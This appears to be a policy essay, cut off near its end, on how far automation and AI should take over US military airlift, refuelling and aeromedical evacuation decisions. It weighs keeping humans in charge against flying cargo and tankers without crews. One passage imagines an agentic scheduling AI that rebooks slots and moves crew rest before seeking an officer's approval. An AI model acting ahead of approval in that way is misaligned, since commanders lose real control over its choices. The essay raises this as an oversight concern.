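# Automation and human decision-making in military air mobility

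## What air mobility involves and who makes its decisions today

Air mobility is the rapid movement of people, materiel and forces by air. Armed forces use it to supply distant units, refuel aircraft in flight and take sick and wounded people to hospital. In the United States, the Air Force's Air Mobility Command does most of this work. The Mobility Forum (2026), the command's magazine, lists the command's functions as airlift, air refuelling, aeromedical evacuation, air mobility support, and command and control.

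Pilots, loadmasters, planners and medical staff do this work today with the help of a good deal of software. Now that aircraft can fly with nobody at the controls, people disagree about how much of the work machines should take over. Some think crews should stay and get better tools. Others think cargo and tanker aircraft can do without crews, and a third group would put the wounded on uncrewed aircraft as well. Each view rests on claims about particular decisions, so it is hard to judge without knowing what those decisions are and who makes them now. The roles described here are American because the American manuals are public. Other countries may divide the work differently.

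### Cargo, fuel and ground support

Airlift means carrying passengers, cargo or forces by air. US doctrine separates flights between theatres (regions that each have one American commander) from flights within a theatre. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Air Mobility Operations* (2013), aircraft assigned to US Transportation Command, which manages military transport worldwide, fly most missions between theatres, while the regional air operations centre normally schedules and controls flights within its own area.

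A transport aircraft can land with its load or drop it by parachute. The Joint Chiefs prefer landing. Airdrop carries a higher risk of injury and damage, and it needs special rigging, trained crews and more planning time, so a crew that finds a runway closed cannot simply drop the load there instead.

In air refuelling, a tanker passes fuel to another aircraft in flight, which can then fly farther or stay up longer. Some tankers also carry patients. *Aeromedical Evacuation (AE) Operations Procedures* (2023), the U.S. Air Force's manual for medical crews, lists the KC-135 and KC-46 tankers among the primary evacuation aircraft. A plan to fly tankers without their crews would therefore affect some of the aircraft that now carry patients.

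Air mobility support is the work done on the ground, which includes opening airfields, handling cargo, servicing aircraft and running control posts. It also includes medical staging units of 10 to 250 beds, which hold patients for 6 to 72 hours until a suitable aircraft arrives.

The Joint Chiefs' publication is old, and the Air Force revised its own air mobility doctrine in 2024. Air University's *LeMay Center, AMC announce major update to air mobility operations doctrine* calls this the first major revision in five years, with more emphasis on manoeuvre and command and control. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-36, Air Mobility Operations* lists new material on command relationships and rearranged chapters, but no change to the basic functions.

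### CASEVAC, MEDEVAC and aeromedical evacuation

Casualty evacuation (CASEVAC) moves casualties on whatever vehicle is available, with no assurance of care on the way. *Aeromedical Evacuation* (2019), a US Air Force guide to tactics, also describes it as "unregulated" movement, meaning that no patient movement centre has matched the casualty to a hospital bed and a means of transport. Medical evacuation (MEDEVAC) uses dedicated ground or air ambulances with permanent medical equipment and attendants. The US Army typically uses helicopters for this. Near the fighting, MEDEVAC is preferred, and CASEVAC is used when MEDEVAC cannot meet the need.

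Aeromedical evacuation usually starts after first treatment. Each service has to get its own casualties from the point of injury to that treatment. Air Force fixed-wing aircraft then move patients over longer distances within the theatre, and only they carry patients out of it. Since the Second World War, most of these patients have come from Army and Marine Corps ground units.

The current U.S. rules on this last kind of movement are in the Air Force policy directive *Worldwide Aeromedical Evacuation (AE) Operations*, dated 9 April 2026. It defines aeromedical evacuation as moving patients "under medical supervision" to and between treatment facilities by air. A doctor watching a monitor from the ground could arguably satisfy that definition, but the directive also requires medical aircrew trained for the mission. It makes the Air Force Surgeon General responsible for ensuring that qualified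 medical personnel accompany every patient for whom a commercial flight is not medically appropriate. Together, these rules mean that someone with medical training has to be in the cabin. The directive does not similarly require a pilot in the cockpit, although the 2023 manual assumes one throughout.

The directive also divides responsibility at the top between the deputy chief of staff for operations and the Surgeon General. The deputy chief leads on airlift and has overall responsibility for evacuation forces and missions. The Surgeon General advises on medicine, supplies qualified staff and sets clinical standards. The same division between flying and medicine applies at every level down to the aircraft.

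### One flight and its decisions

A hypothetical mission shows how the work is divided. A C-130, a four-engine turboprop transport that can use short runways, leaves a main base with two pilots, a loadmaster, and pallets of rations and generator parts for an island garrison. When the aircraft is an hour away, fog closes the island's only runway. While the crew are working out where to go, the air operations centre calls and asks them to collect two wounded soldiers from beside an airstrip on another island, because the C-130 is the closest aircraft.

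| Decision | In the example | Who decides now |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the mission | Whether to send a C-130 at all | A commander with execution authority, through the air operations centre |
| Ranking it | The garrison's rations against other units' requests | The theatre's distribution centre gives the priority; airlift planners schedule by it |
| Routing | Path, airspace and airfields | Planners and flight managers in the air operations centre |
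| Loading | Pallets first, then room for two litters | Planners on the ground, then the loadmaster and medical crew |
| Flying | Handling the aircraft | The pilot in command |
| Clearing a patient to fly | Whether each soldier can stand the flight | The validating flight surgeon |
| Treating the patient | Oxygen, drugs, a change of plan if a soldier gets worse | The medical crew director, or a critical care physician if one is aboard |
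| Diverting | Leaving the fogged-in island; going to the other one | The pilot in command for safety; the air operations centre for a new task |
| Accepting the risk | Landing at an unfamiliar strip with cargo aboard | A commander at the level that the unit's thresholds require; the pilot in command for what comes up in flight |

Planning for the cargo run began about four days before take-off. An air operations centre is the headquarters from which an air commander plans and controls flying in a region. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024) sets out the fixed sequence that the centre's air mobility division follows. More than 96 hours ahead, staff establish which aircraft, airfields and ground equipment they will have. Between 96 and 84 hours ahead, they allocate aircraft according to the air commander's guidance. Between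 84 and 72 hours, requirements planners collect the movement requests validated by the theatre's deployment and distribution operations centre, sort them by a joint priority list, and work out how ground crews will handle each load. Between 72 and 36 hours, airlift planners assign aircraft. Between 36 and 18 hours, they build the individual missions while checking weather, airspace, airfield restrictions, crew duty time and diplomatic clearances. Most of these planners are captains, majors and sergeants.

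Under the U.S. Air Force evacuation manual, commanders with execution authority form the plans, allocate the aircraft and approve the missions, and the arrangements for patients are the same as for any other airlift. The 618th Air Operations Center in Illinois has the corresponding role for flights between theatres. Under Air Mobility Command's *Roles, Responsibilities, Relationships, and Authorities* (2020), the head of the command delegates tactical control to the centre's commander. The centre's staff direct and monitor airlift, refuelling, evacuation and support missions around the world. A U.S. Air Force manual of 2026 places flight management inside the 618th and its counterparts for Europe and the Pacific, so much of the routing is already done far from the cockpit.

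Several people share responsibility for loading. The requirements planners identify hazardous cargo, pallets that must travel joined together and the cabin layout the load needs. If patients are flying, the controlling centre should determine the size and make-up of the patient load. The charge medical technician makes sure the medical equipment is aboard and working, and the medical crew agrees with the loadmaster on how to secure anyone without a seat. Patients and cargo may share an aircraft, but in the example pallets fill the C-130's floor, so somebody has to decide which of them to leave at the airstrip to make room for the litters. The requirements planners will then have to re-plan the delivery of whatever did not reach the garrison.

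In the air, most decision-making authority shifts to the pilot in command. The U.S. Air Force manual gives the pilot "ultimate mission authority" and responsibility for each course of action. *Aircraft Commander* (Bordenave, 2024) divides the job into accomplishing the mission safely, operating the aircraft, and looking after the welfare of everyone aboard. Bordenave, who manages Air Mobility Command's training programme on crew coordination and error, takes this list from the command's flying rules.

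"Diverting" means two different things in this story. Turning away from a fogged-in runway is a safety decision made by the pilot. Going to the second island is a new task, and the centre's air mobility control team handles such immediate requests. Under the U.S. Air Force tactics guide, the centre can divert an aircraft already in the system for urgent or priority patients instead of launching an alert crew or hiring a civilian air ambulance. The centre can give the order, but the pilot still has to judge whether the aircraft has enough fuel and the strip is long enough. If planners had chosen that strip in advance and it lacked approval, a team with specialists in tactics, intelligence, weather and airspace would have studied it about three days before the flight. The C-130 crew has to assess it before their spare fuel runs out, with whatever help the centre's tactics officer can give by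 radio.

Even if an aircraft has space, a patient movement requirements centre must find the right hospital bed, transport and medical crew before the two soldiers can become aeromedical evacuation patients. A validating flight surgeon, a physician who works with the centre, must be able to ensure proper care and give medical direction throughout the journey. The aeromedical evacuation control team, a separate group in the air operations centre, arranges the flight only after the request is validated.

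The soldiers also need medical care during the flight. Air Force rules give priority to an aircraft already in flight over a special launch, but they treat such a flight as an unscheduled evacuation mission, with evacuation crew members trained for that aircraft. A deployed crew normally has two flight nurses and three technicians. The C-130 in the example left without a medical crew. It can pick one up first and lose time, or meet one at the strip if one is nearby. If it carries the soldiers without anyone qualified to treat them, the flight is casualty evacuation, regardless of the type of aircraft or the pilots' skill. This classification is also relevant to the aircraft's legal status.

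When a medical crew is aboard, its director, a qualified flight nurse, is responsible for the patients' safety and medical well-being and has the final say on patient management. The nurse also advises the pilot on any condition or equipment that affects how the aircraft should be flown. If patients need intensive care, a critical care team may join, and its physician becomes the clinical authority. The flight surgeon on the ground can hand medical direction to that physician, but the team still takes operational direction from the nurse. On paper, the nurse's final say and the physician's clinical authority overlap. The workable reading is that the physician decides the treatment of critical patients and the nurse runs the medical mission as a whole.

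Risk acceptance, a named person's decision that a mission is worth its danger to people and aircraft, is harder to assign to one office. Air Mobility Command has a separate instruction for risk management in flying, and The Mobility Forum's *Integrating Risk and Readiness Campaign, Phase Two* (2025) asked every level of command to review its unit's risk thresholds, so that risk is accepted at the appropriate level and the ratings fit the current mission. The greater the assessed risk, the more senior the person who has to accept it. A separate Air Force rule ties the human judgement that an automated system needs to the risk involved. In the example, whoever accepted the risk of the cargo run did so for a familiar runway and a load of rations, which hardly covers landing at an unfamiliar airstrip to pick up wounded soldiers. A commander can accept the new risk if there is time to call one;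 otherwise the decision falls to the pilot.

The pilot in command has even more authority when out of normal communication. Under the 2023 manual, the pilot then carries on with the last known orders or the best course of action. The manual also requires patient movement to keep working when command links are weak or absent. The present system thus relies on a person aboard to decide when nobody else can, and any uncrewed replacement would need another way to make those decisions.

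### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation is a machine carrying out a narrow, repetitive task that involves no choice, such as an autopilot holding the C-130 at a set height and heading. Autonomy is a machine choosing among actions to reach several goals, within the authority people have delegated to it. Software would be exercising autonomy if it received a report of the fog, weighed fuel, weather and the urgency of the cargo, and picked another airfield. Augmentation is a machine informing or assisting people who still make the decision, such as a screen that shows the pilot every runway within range.

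Three further terms describe how a person stands to a machine's choice.

- **Human in the loop:** the machine recommends and a person decides. Software ranks the airfields that the C-130 can reach and puts one at the top; the pilot accepts it or picks another.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine's choice goes ahead unless a person vetoes it. After a delay, scheduling software reshuffles the day's tanker flights and sends out the new timings in ten minutes unless the duty officer stops it.
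- **Human out of the loop:** the machine decides and no person can override it. An uncrewed cargo aircraft loses its link to its supervisors and chooses a landing field for itself.

The US Air Force publishes these three constructs for information and does not endorse them as policy, so they do not establish that a given flight must have a person in the loop.

The terms apply to a choice at a given moment, so the same aircraft can move from one to another. A cargo drone may fly with a supervisor on the loop until the link drops, after which nobody can intervene. If the drone's only response to a lost link is to fly back to its departure base, a person made that decision before take-off and the aircraft is carrying it out by automation. In the human pilot's rule for radio silence, "last known orders" could be a stored instruction, but "best course of action" requires a choice among goals,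 so a machine that followed the rule would need autonomy.

If software flew the C-130 in place of its two pilots, a commander would still approve the mission, the distribution centre would still rank the rations against other cargo, and planners would still route the flight. The flight surgeon would still clear the soldiers, and a flight nurse in the cabin would still treat them, since an uncrewed aircraft has no flight crew but may carry other people. Only the pilots' decisions would need to be reassigned: handling the aircraft, turning away from the fog, judging the second airstrip, accepting a risk that nobody foresaw, and acting when the radio is silent. Software need not take over all of these. It could fly the aircraft while a supervisor on the ground picks the alternate airfield from its recommendations and refers the new risk to a commander, for as long as the communications link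 holds.

Software can also make decisions for an aircraft that has a crew. Two pilots may fly a route that software chose, with a load that software ranked ahead of another unit's, and the people aboard may have no way of knowing whether either choice was good. The presence of a crew is therefore a poor guide to who makes the decisions. Evidence about one decision also does not carry over to another. For example, a drone's safe landing at the second island is evidence that it flew well, but not that the soldiers were fit to travel or should have gone ahead of the garrison's rations.

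## The case for keeping people in charge and giving them better tools

People who want to keep humans in charge of air mobility want software to assist people and leave the decisions to them. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1 Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), machines augment airmen, the service's word for all its members, and airmen keep military discretion. The amount of human judgement should also increase with the harm an error would do.

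Under this rule, a software estimate of when a pallet will arrive needs little human review, but a recommendation to fly a patient with a collapsed lung at a high cabin altitude needs careful review. The rule doesn't require a pilot in the cockpit, because a supervisor on the ground could make the judgement as long as the communications link held. Keeping crews aboard therefore needs further arguments, some of which Air Mobility Command's leaders have made.

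### What the command's leaders have said

Lieutenant General Brian Robinson, then the command's deputy commander, said in June 2021 that a machine could decide, or at least recommend, "what is the most important thing out the door" (Elliot, *AMC Deputy Commander, Lt Gen Brian Robinson*). He would not want one to decide whether to go to war. Citing experts in artificial intelligence, he said that machines could help with decisions and even make minor ones, but that a person should press the button.

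Almost every decision in air mobility falls between those two examples. Even the one Robinson would hand over is not always minor, because it may determine whether one unit's rations or another unit's wounded go first. He was also describing a hope, since in 2021 the command's staff still tracked aircraft and crews largely by hand and got their best information about an aircraft's condition when it arrived at a base.

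Major General Michael Stough, then the command's director of strategic plans, had looked for a middle ground seven years earlier, in a conference briefing dated 16 September 2014 in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Association Air and Space Symposium*. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he would not say that the command was going "all the way to unmanned". He thought more autonomy might let it fly with fewer crew members, or might make crews safer and help them make decisions. A decision aid leaves the size of the crew unchanged, while a smaller crew has fewer people to notice mistakes, including the software's.

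Other leaders of the command have gone further than Stough. General Darren McDew, who headed it in 2014, told the same conference that the tanker two generations after the KC-46 could very well be unmanned, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Simple as X, Y, and Z*. General Mike Minihan, who led the command from 2021 to 2024 according to The War Zone's *Straight Talk On State Of U.S. Airlift Capabilities*, planned to test autonomy on the KC-135. The War Zone's *Tests Planned For KC-135s That Can Fly Themselves, Act As Drone Motherships* describes the immediate purpose as reducing the crew's workload, and removing crews as a later possibility. TechRadar's *USAF considering 'very large' autonomous airborne tankers to replace KC-135, KC-46* (2026) quotes the present commander, Lieutenant General Daniel Tulley, as saying in September 2026 that he did not believe a future refuelling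 aircraft "has to be manned".

The public position on planning software is firmer. The 618th Air Operations Center, which runs the command's flights between theatres, is developing NITMRE, a system that searches chats, documents and scheduling data for matters that need attention. Fosnot wrote in *NITMRE* in the autumn of 2026 that the system "does not make the call", which remains with airmen. Fosnot is a staff writer for The Mobility Forum, which carries a disclaimer on its masthead that its articles do not necessarily reflect command policy, but the statement matches what officials have said under their own names. In August 2025, Donald Anderson, the command's director of analyses, preferred the term "augmented intelligence" because he wanted software to multiply what people can do without replacing their judgement, as Fosnot reported in *Harnessing AI and Data Analytics for Mobility Operations*.

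Lieutenant General Rebecca Sonkiss, the interim commander in February 2026, also spoke of getting tools to airmen. Little (2026) reports in *AMC interim commander emphasizes Airmen, aircraft readiness importance at AFA* that her main worry was mobility aircraft's lack of data connections. Neither she nor Anderson argued that a transport aircraft must always have pilots. Nothing the command has said about its planning centre contradicts Tulley's view on tankers.

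### The argument and its premises

Put together, these positions amount to an argument with four premises.

1. Missions depend on context that is absent from the data.
2. Errors can kill passengers and patients.
3. Someone must answer for the risk.
4. Tools for people already bring much of the gain that automation promises.

If all four hold, machines should inform and recommend, and people should decide, above all when lives are at stake.

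The command's safety staff argue in The Mobility Forum that small, unpredictable variations occur on every flight, and that flights end well because crews manage them. They repeat a conference speaker's claim that human capabilities account for one hundred percent of successful operations. That figure proves very little, because if people were in charge of every flight in the record, they get the credit for every success, and the record cannot show how software would have done. An anecdote from Brigadier General Derek Salmi, the command's director of operations, is better evidence, though it is only one case. On one of his early deployments, a boom operator (the crew member who steers a tanker's refuelling pipe) spotted a hazard on the ground that the rest of the crew might have missed.

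Some of the missing context is also entering the data. NITMRE turns informal chat messages into data that software can use. Anderson described programs that extract lessons from operational messages, and the safety staff ask crews to report how they dealt with each hazard. A planner who knows that an airfield's only forklift is broken has an advantage over the software only until somebody mentions it in a chat. The case for human judgement would weaken every year if it rested only on facts like this.

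Visser (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*: a force can automate the collection of data, but deciding what matters most depends on politics, personalities and international relations. Better sensors would not settle what matters most, because the answer does not depend on a missing fact. Visser writes about combat aircraft for the Australian Defence Force and supports the argument with invented scenarios, so it is reasoning about air power in general and does not draw on any trial of transport aircraft.

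Visser and Robinson disagree about prioritisation. Visser puts it first among the reasons for keeping a person in the loop, while Robinson picked it as something a machine might do. The American split between setting priorities and scheduling by them may reconcile the two views. Software could apply a settled priority list to 200 pallets faster than any planner, and a person would still decide whether the garrison's rations now matter more than the list implies.

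The danger to passengers and patients supports human control only if people make fewer fatal errors than the software would, or catch enough of the software's errors to justify keeping them in charge. Keeping crews aboard also puts their own lives at risk. A KC-135 crashed in western Iraq on 12 March 2026, killing all six people aboard, as Newsbeast's *Μετά τη συντριβή αμερικανικού τάνκερ στον πόλεμο με το Ιράν* reported while investigators were still looking for the cause. The crash does not show that the crew erred or that software would have done better.

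The need for someone to answer for the risk is easier to defend. Visser writes that commanders receive responsibility for failures and their consequences along with their authority. Colonel John Kelley, until recently the command's safety director, told The Mobility Forum that understanding how to identify, reduce and accept risk is a critical skill for what the Air Force faces next. The need for accountability supports having a named and competent person responsible for every mission, but that person need not be aboard, since a commander can accept the risk of an uncrewed flight from a desk. Accountability also requires that a colonel who signs a computer's risk rating know what went into it, because otherwise the signature is only a formality. This paragraph does not address what the law requires of that colonel.

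The command's best-documented example of the gains comes from Mobility Guardian 23, a multinational exercise in the Pacific. More than 120 observers produced over 600 observations and 45 after-action reports. Analyzing such reports used to take weeks, and Anderson said software now finds the main trends in near real time. Fosnot similarly claims that NITMRE does some tasks in a fraction of the days or weeks they took airmen.

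The Air Force wants the same kind of help for tanker crews. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force wants AI to assist aerial refueling*, describes a plan for software that would analyse video from the tanker's cameras and give the crew prompt feedback on the refuelling, but leave all decisions to them.

China's air force has a system that comes closer to making refueling decisions itself. According to Newsbeast, relaying another outlet's report, the software tracks how much fuel each participating aircraft has, matches fighters to tankers and sends each pilot a recommendation. Fighters used to head for the nearest tanker, which left some tankers overloaded and others idle. The air force first tried the system in training exercises in late 2025. An officer on the project calls it highly efficient, but the report gives no measured results.

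Most of these claims come from the organisations that own the software, and they concern speed. None shows that commanders who got their answers sooner made better choices. The claims also leave out the gain that matters most to supporters of uncrewed aircraft, which is putting fewer people in danger. Better tools can provide much of the gain in a planning centre, but not on a tanker within range of enemy missiles, where the crew would still be at risk.

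Sonkiss complains that mobility aircraft are poorly connected, and a tool that needs live data is of little use to a crew that cannot receive it. Poor connections would hurt an uncrewed aircraft's supervisor even more, because a pilot who loses contact can still look out of the window and choose a runway. Visser makes the same point about fighter pilots, who must judge fuel and threats from the cockpit when they lose touch with headquarters. This may be the strongest practical reason to keep someone aboard mobility aircraft, though it would weaken if the connections improved or if software proved able to make those choices alone.

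### Applying the rule to cargo and to a patient

The doctrine note's rule does not specify how much judgement a given level of harm requires, so two commanders can follow it and reach different decisions. Suppose the C-130 in the earlier example has software that can choose another airfield when fog closes the island's runway. One commander reasons that the cargo is replaceable, the alternative airfields are familiar and a poor choice would cause a day's delay, so she lets the software's choice stand unless the duty officer vetoes it. A second commander requires an officer to make the choice because he considers the three crew members, the garrison clinic waiting for one of the generator parts and the shortage of C-130s in the theatre.

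They could also disagree about how to measure harm. If only the size of the possible harm counts, every flight with people aboard needs close human attention, however good the software becomes. If likelihood also counts, people could hand decisions to software with a long, good record, even on passenger flights. Aviation has already handed over functions one at a time in this way; Visser's main example is the autopilot. Counting likelihood seems more sensible, but it requires figures on how often the software errs, and these are hard to get for rare emergencies.

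The rule also gives some support to flying routine cargo without a crew, even though the doctrine was written to keep airmen in charge. Supporters of augmentation may not welcome this. Taking the crew off the C-130 removes three people whom an error could kill. People on the ground and in other aircraft would still be at risk, as would the cargo, but the possible harm would be smaller, so the rule would require less human judgement than it does with the crew aboard.

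For routine cargo, the rule allows planners to delegate much of their work. Software could rank the pallets, draft the route and work out the load while a planner checks only the unusual cases. Handling the aircraft is more dangerous, because a mistake on landing can destroy it. But a flight can stop being routine in the air, as it does once the operations centre sends the C-130 for the two wounded soldiers, and somebody has to notice. If the software alone decides when that has happened, it has taken over one of the most important decisions of the day.

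Suppose a critical care team is treating one of the soldiers in flight for a chest wound, and his oxygen level starts to fall an hour from the hospital. The aircraft can descend, which raises the cabin pressure but burns more fuel. It can also divert to a nearer airfield with a smaller hospital, or carry on. Software can calculate the fuel, the flying time and how long the oxygen supply will last. The physician has to judge whether the soldier will survive each option, and the pilot has to judge whether the aircraft can fly it safely. Under either reading of harm, the rule leaves those decisions to both of them.

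But delay is also dangerous to this patient. If the physician and pilot spend ten minutes discussing a recommendation that was right from the start, the discussion has made things worse. Adding people to the approval chain would satisfy the wording of the rule, but the delay might kill the soldier. More human judgement therefore has to mean judgement by the right person, with the right information, in the time available.

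Air Mobility Command could make the rule usable by tying it to the risk ratings that units already give their missions. Software could act on low-risk flights unless a person vetoed it, while a person would have to make the decision on the rest. The two commanders would then at least have to give the same answer about the same flight, although someone would still have to defend where to draw the line between the two kinds of supervision.

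### What a person adds by approving

Critics of augmentation doubt that requiring human approval gives people much control. If a planner sees only what the software shows, has two minutes to review it and nearly always agrees, they argue, the software has made the decision and the planner has only delayed it and formally approved it.

Speed makes this worse. In Air Force experiments on battle management in 2025, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems within an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (2026). A commander who spent the whole hour reviewing them would have about 0.6 seconds for each. In practice the software would have to pick a handful to display, and the commander would have no say over the rest. These were combat problems, not airlift schedules, but a planner who sees only the top of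 a ranked list of missions is in a similar position. If the software ranks a critical patient's flight near the bottom, the planner may not see the mistake in time to object.

Supporters of augmentation acknowledge some risks. Anderson named false outputs and over-reliance. Fosnot concedes that NITMRE can be incomplete or wrong, and cites emerging research linking heavy reliance on such tools to weaker critical thinking. Supporters reply that airmen must question the results and validate the information.

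This is sound advice, but a planner who opens every original message to check a summary loses much of the time that the software saved, and one who checks only what looks odd will miss the errors that look normal. Checking is most useful when the person has information that the software lacks, as a loadmaster standing on a muddy airstrip does. A planner in Illinois reading the software's summary of a chat may not, so the reply is more convincing for crews than for the planning staff whom Fosnot had in mind.

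Visser suggests that air forces set operators against AI planners in exercises and look for where the humans decide differently. Air Mobility Command could do this with past missions by giving human planners and software the same information, recording each disagreement and having experienced crews judge the results. If the human planners' changes usually improved the plan, the command would know where to keep planners involved. If they hardly ever changed anything, or usually made the plan worse, the only reason to require their approval would be to keep a person responsible for the decision.

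The NITMRE team plans to explore agentic AI, software that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little prompting. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, writes that making leaders and operators comfortable with such agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions. An agent might find a delayed flight, book a new landing slot and move the crew's rest period before asking an officer to approve the revised schedule. By then it has already made several choices. If the command wants to keep saying that the software does not make the call, it may fairly soon have to specify which of those steps count as decisions.

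## The case for removing crews from cargo and tanker aircraft

Even with better tools, the crew of a transport aircraft are still exposed to enemy missiles and bad weather. Supporters of uncrewed airlift and refuelling want to take them off the aircraft. They argue that this would remove the risk to crews, avoid tying up large aircraft with small loads, stop crew rest from limiting flying, and allow more frequent deliveries to scattered bases.

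Suppose enemy missiles now cover the island garrison in the earlier example, and its clinic urgently needs a 300-pound generator part. Sending the C-130 would risk three people and an aircraft able to lift about 42,000 pounds to deliver that one part. A small uncrewed aircraft could deliver it tonight and return tomorrow with a ton of rations. If a missile brought it down, the garrison would lose some food, but no crew would die.

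### Evidence from Afghanistan and Iraq

Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan needed small deliveries to remote places. *Unmanned Intratheater Airlift* (McGowan, 2010) reports that in September 2009 three-quarters of troop locations in the two countries depended on road convoys, airdrops or aircraft that can land vertically. Only about 24 percent of forward bases in Afghanistan could take a C-130 or larger aircraft. A request for supplies already in the theatre took about 72 hours to fill.

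About 80 percent of supplies went by road. Roadside bombs killed 1,503 American service members in Iraq between March 2003 and September 2007, though McGowan, then an Air Force major, notes that not all of them died on supply convoys. In those wars, replacing a convoy with an aircraft would have protected truck drivers more than pilots.

Aircrews also died in accidents. Disorientation and blinding dust or snow contributed to at least 70 American helicopter accidents in the two theatres between September 2001 and December 2009, with 64 deaths. McGowan argued that an aircraft landing by radar altimeter and satellite navigation would not become disoriented. That is plausible, but software can also fail, and only flight trials can show how often.

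Crew rest is a limited argument for removing crews. Suppose each round trip to the island takes three hours, including time on the ground. One crew with a twelve-hour duty day can make four trips a day. Two crews could make eight, as could an uncrewed aircraft flying around the clock. Removing the crew therefore adds flying hours only when crews are short. This can happen, as Manske (2004) showed in *Unmanned Airlift* by naming the numbers of aircraft and crew members as the limit on airlift to Afghanistan. McGowan's design also kept a pilot and a sensor operator watching from the ground, who would need rest too, although they could hand over to the next shift in mid-flight.

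### Proposals from 1995 to 2023

In 1995 a panel of the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board ranked uncrewed transport 12th of 18 possible advances in mobility, according to Manske. Manske, who had flown tankers and the C-17 jet transport, wanted large uncrewed aircraft to make up a long-standing shortage of airlift between theatres. Up to six would fly in formation with a crewed "mother ship", and operators in its cargo hold would control them. He chose a formation because air traffic procedures could not yet accommodate large uncrewed aircraft flying on their own. The aircraft would carry no passengers, at least until they had proved safe, and he thought they would be feasible by 2022.

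Manske argued mainly from cost, because he considered danger to crews a less important factor in transport than in other military flying. The Air Force was paying roughly $318 million for each C-17. Manske took a three-to-one price ratio from a comparison of a crewed fighter with uncrewed combat aircraft then in development, and calculated that the money for 60 C-17s would buy 180 uncrewed transports. Carrying 80,000 pounds each, these would lift 14.4 million pounds, compared with 10.2 million for the C-17s. That is a gain of 41 percent, though Manske gives it as 43 percent.

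Nobody had built such an aircraft, so the ratio was a guess, and Manske called his findings provisional. The 60 C-17s would have cost about $19 billion altogether, so his claim that the Air Force could save trillions of dollars cannot be right. Another rule of thumb in his study, a saving of 10 to 15 percent, gives at most $2.5 billion.

McGowan proposed a much smaller aircraft that would carry about 3,000 pounds to a point more than 500 nautical miles away, land vertically, and have enough fuel to return. Soldiers would approve the landing on a handheld device, lower the cargo with a built-in hoist, and press a button to send the aircraft home. It would take over urgent small loads and leave large loads and most passengers to crewed aircraft. McGowan thought the technology already existed but admitted that companies were still developing some of it and owned the rights to most of it.

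The Scientific Advisory Board returned to the subject in a 2023 study of how to supply forces across the Indo-Pacific. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Here's What USAF's Science Board Is Studying Now* reported that the board had listed autonomous technologies, along with electric and hybrid aircraft, as potentially useful. The board was listing technologies to examine, so this is weak evidence that it favoured removing crews.

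### What the Air Force said in September 2026

Sixteen years after McGowan's paper, the Air Force still had no approved, separately funded programme to buy an uncrewed cargo aircraft. General Kenneth Wilsbach, its chief of staff, said on 14 September 2026 that there was "no programme of record just yet". According to Shephard's *AFA 2026* (2026), he added that the service was looking at demonstrators to see what was available.

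General Tulley thinks a tanker could fly without a crew, but that prospect is more distant. TechRadar reports that he also asked how the Air Force could provide one with enough scale and range. He said that a tanker able to cover the distances would be huge, and that no fully autonomous aircraft of that size flies today. *Air Force contemplates unmanned tankers* (Williams, 2026) likewise describes autonomy for very large aircraft as unavailable for now but on its way.

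His deputy, Major General Gerald Donohue, told reporters that "the last KC-135 pilot has not been born" (Stassis, 2026, *Tanker fleet modernization will continue for decades, US Air Force officials say*). Taken literally, the remark means that pilots will still be flying the KC-135 in the late 2040s.

The Air Force's plans for its next tanker are unsettled. William Bailey, its acquisition chief, said it would develop ways to protect its tankers and would not pursue a new one, according to Defense Daily's *No USAF Pursuit of NGAS, As Service Examines Future Self-Protection for Tankers* (2026). The following Monday, the Department of the Air Force said it was not taking a next-generation tanker "off the table", as Defense Daily's *Department of the Air Force Focused on Mission Systems for Future Tanker* reported. The service spent $12 million this year studying a new tanker design. For 2027,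 it proposes dropping that item and requests $13 million for advanced refuelling systems.

Cargo aircraft are under review too. *USAF Assessing Feasibility Of Restarting C-17 Production* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Air Force was about to begin a wider study of future airlift. A restarted C-17 line would presumably produce aircraft with cockpits. These officials did not rule out removing crews, but they announced no funding for a large uncrewed aircraft.

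### The SkyCourier UX and Chinese cargo drones

Companies have moved faster with small aircraft. At the same conference, Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna aircraft, and Merlin, which makes software that flies aircraft, presented the SkyCourier UX. It is a concept for an uncrewed version of a twin-engine turboprop that American regulators have certified. According to AVweb, the aircraft is meant to carry about 6,000 pounds, hold up to three standard air-cargo containers, and take off and land automatically on unimproved runways.

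One version replaces the cockpit with cargo space behind a large opening in the nose. The companies are considering a built-in loading system and landing gear that lets the aircraft kneel. This kind of design provides more room and easier loading, but it rules out putting a pilot back aboard for a difficult flight. The companies are also studying pilot-optional flights.

Textron Aviation (2026), the maker, claims that the aircraft would fill a gap between small cargo drones and large transports and free the main fleet for other work. The aircraft has not flown, and the companies have announced no dates for flight tests or production. Merlin's chief executive, Matt George, says that its software has flown hundreds of autonomous flights on other aircraft. Those flights may show that the software can fly, but not that a kneeling aircraft with a nose door works on a rough strip.

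Two Chinese manufacturers, the drone maker Tengden and the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China, each announced the first flight of a new uncrewed cargo aircraft in 2024 (Trevithick, 2024, *Work Toward KC-135 Tankers That Fly Themselves, Uncrewed Cargo Aircraft Pressing Ahead*). Tengden says its aircraft can carry 2,000 kilograms (about 4,410 pounds), which at the time was more than any similar aircraft the US Air Force had publicly tested could carry.

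If built, the SkyCourier UX would carry about a third more. *Cessna Cuts Cockpit Out Of SkyCourier Cargo Hauler For Uncrewed Logistics* (Seck, 2026) describes China as moving "at warp speed" in this field. The two first flights show that Chinese companies can build such aircraft, but not that China's armed forces can supply a garrison with them, which would also take trained ground crews, reliable links and many more aircraft.

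### Cost per hour and cost per ton-mile

Small aircraft look inexpensive when compared by hourly cost. In fiscal 2023, an hour's flying cost $7,671 in a C-130J, the current version of the C-130, and $20,941 in a C-17A. The autonomous Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that Joby Aviation has flown in Air Force exercises, should cost far less. At an assumed $1,000 an hour, including its supervisor on the ground, it would cost about an eighth as much as the C-130J and a twentieth as much as the C-17A.

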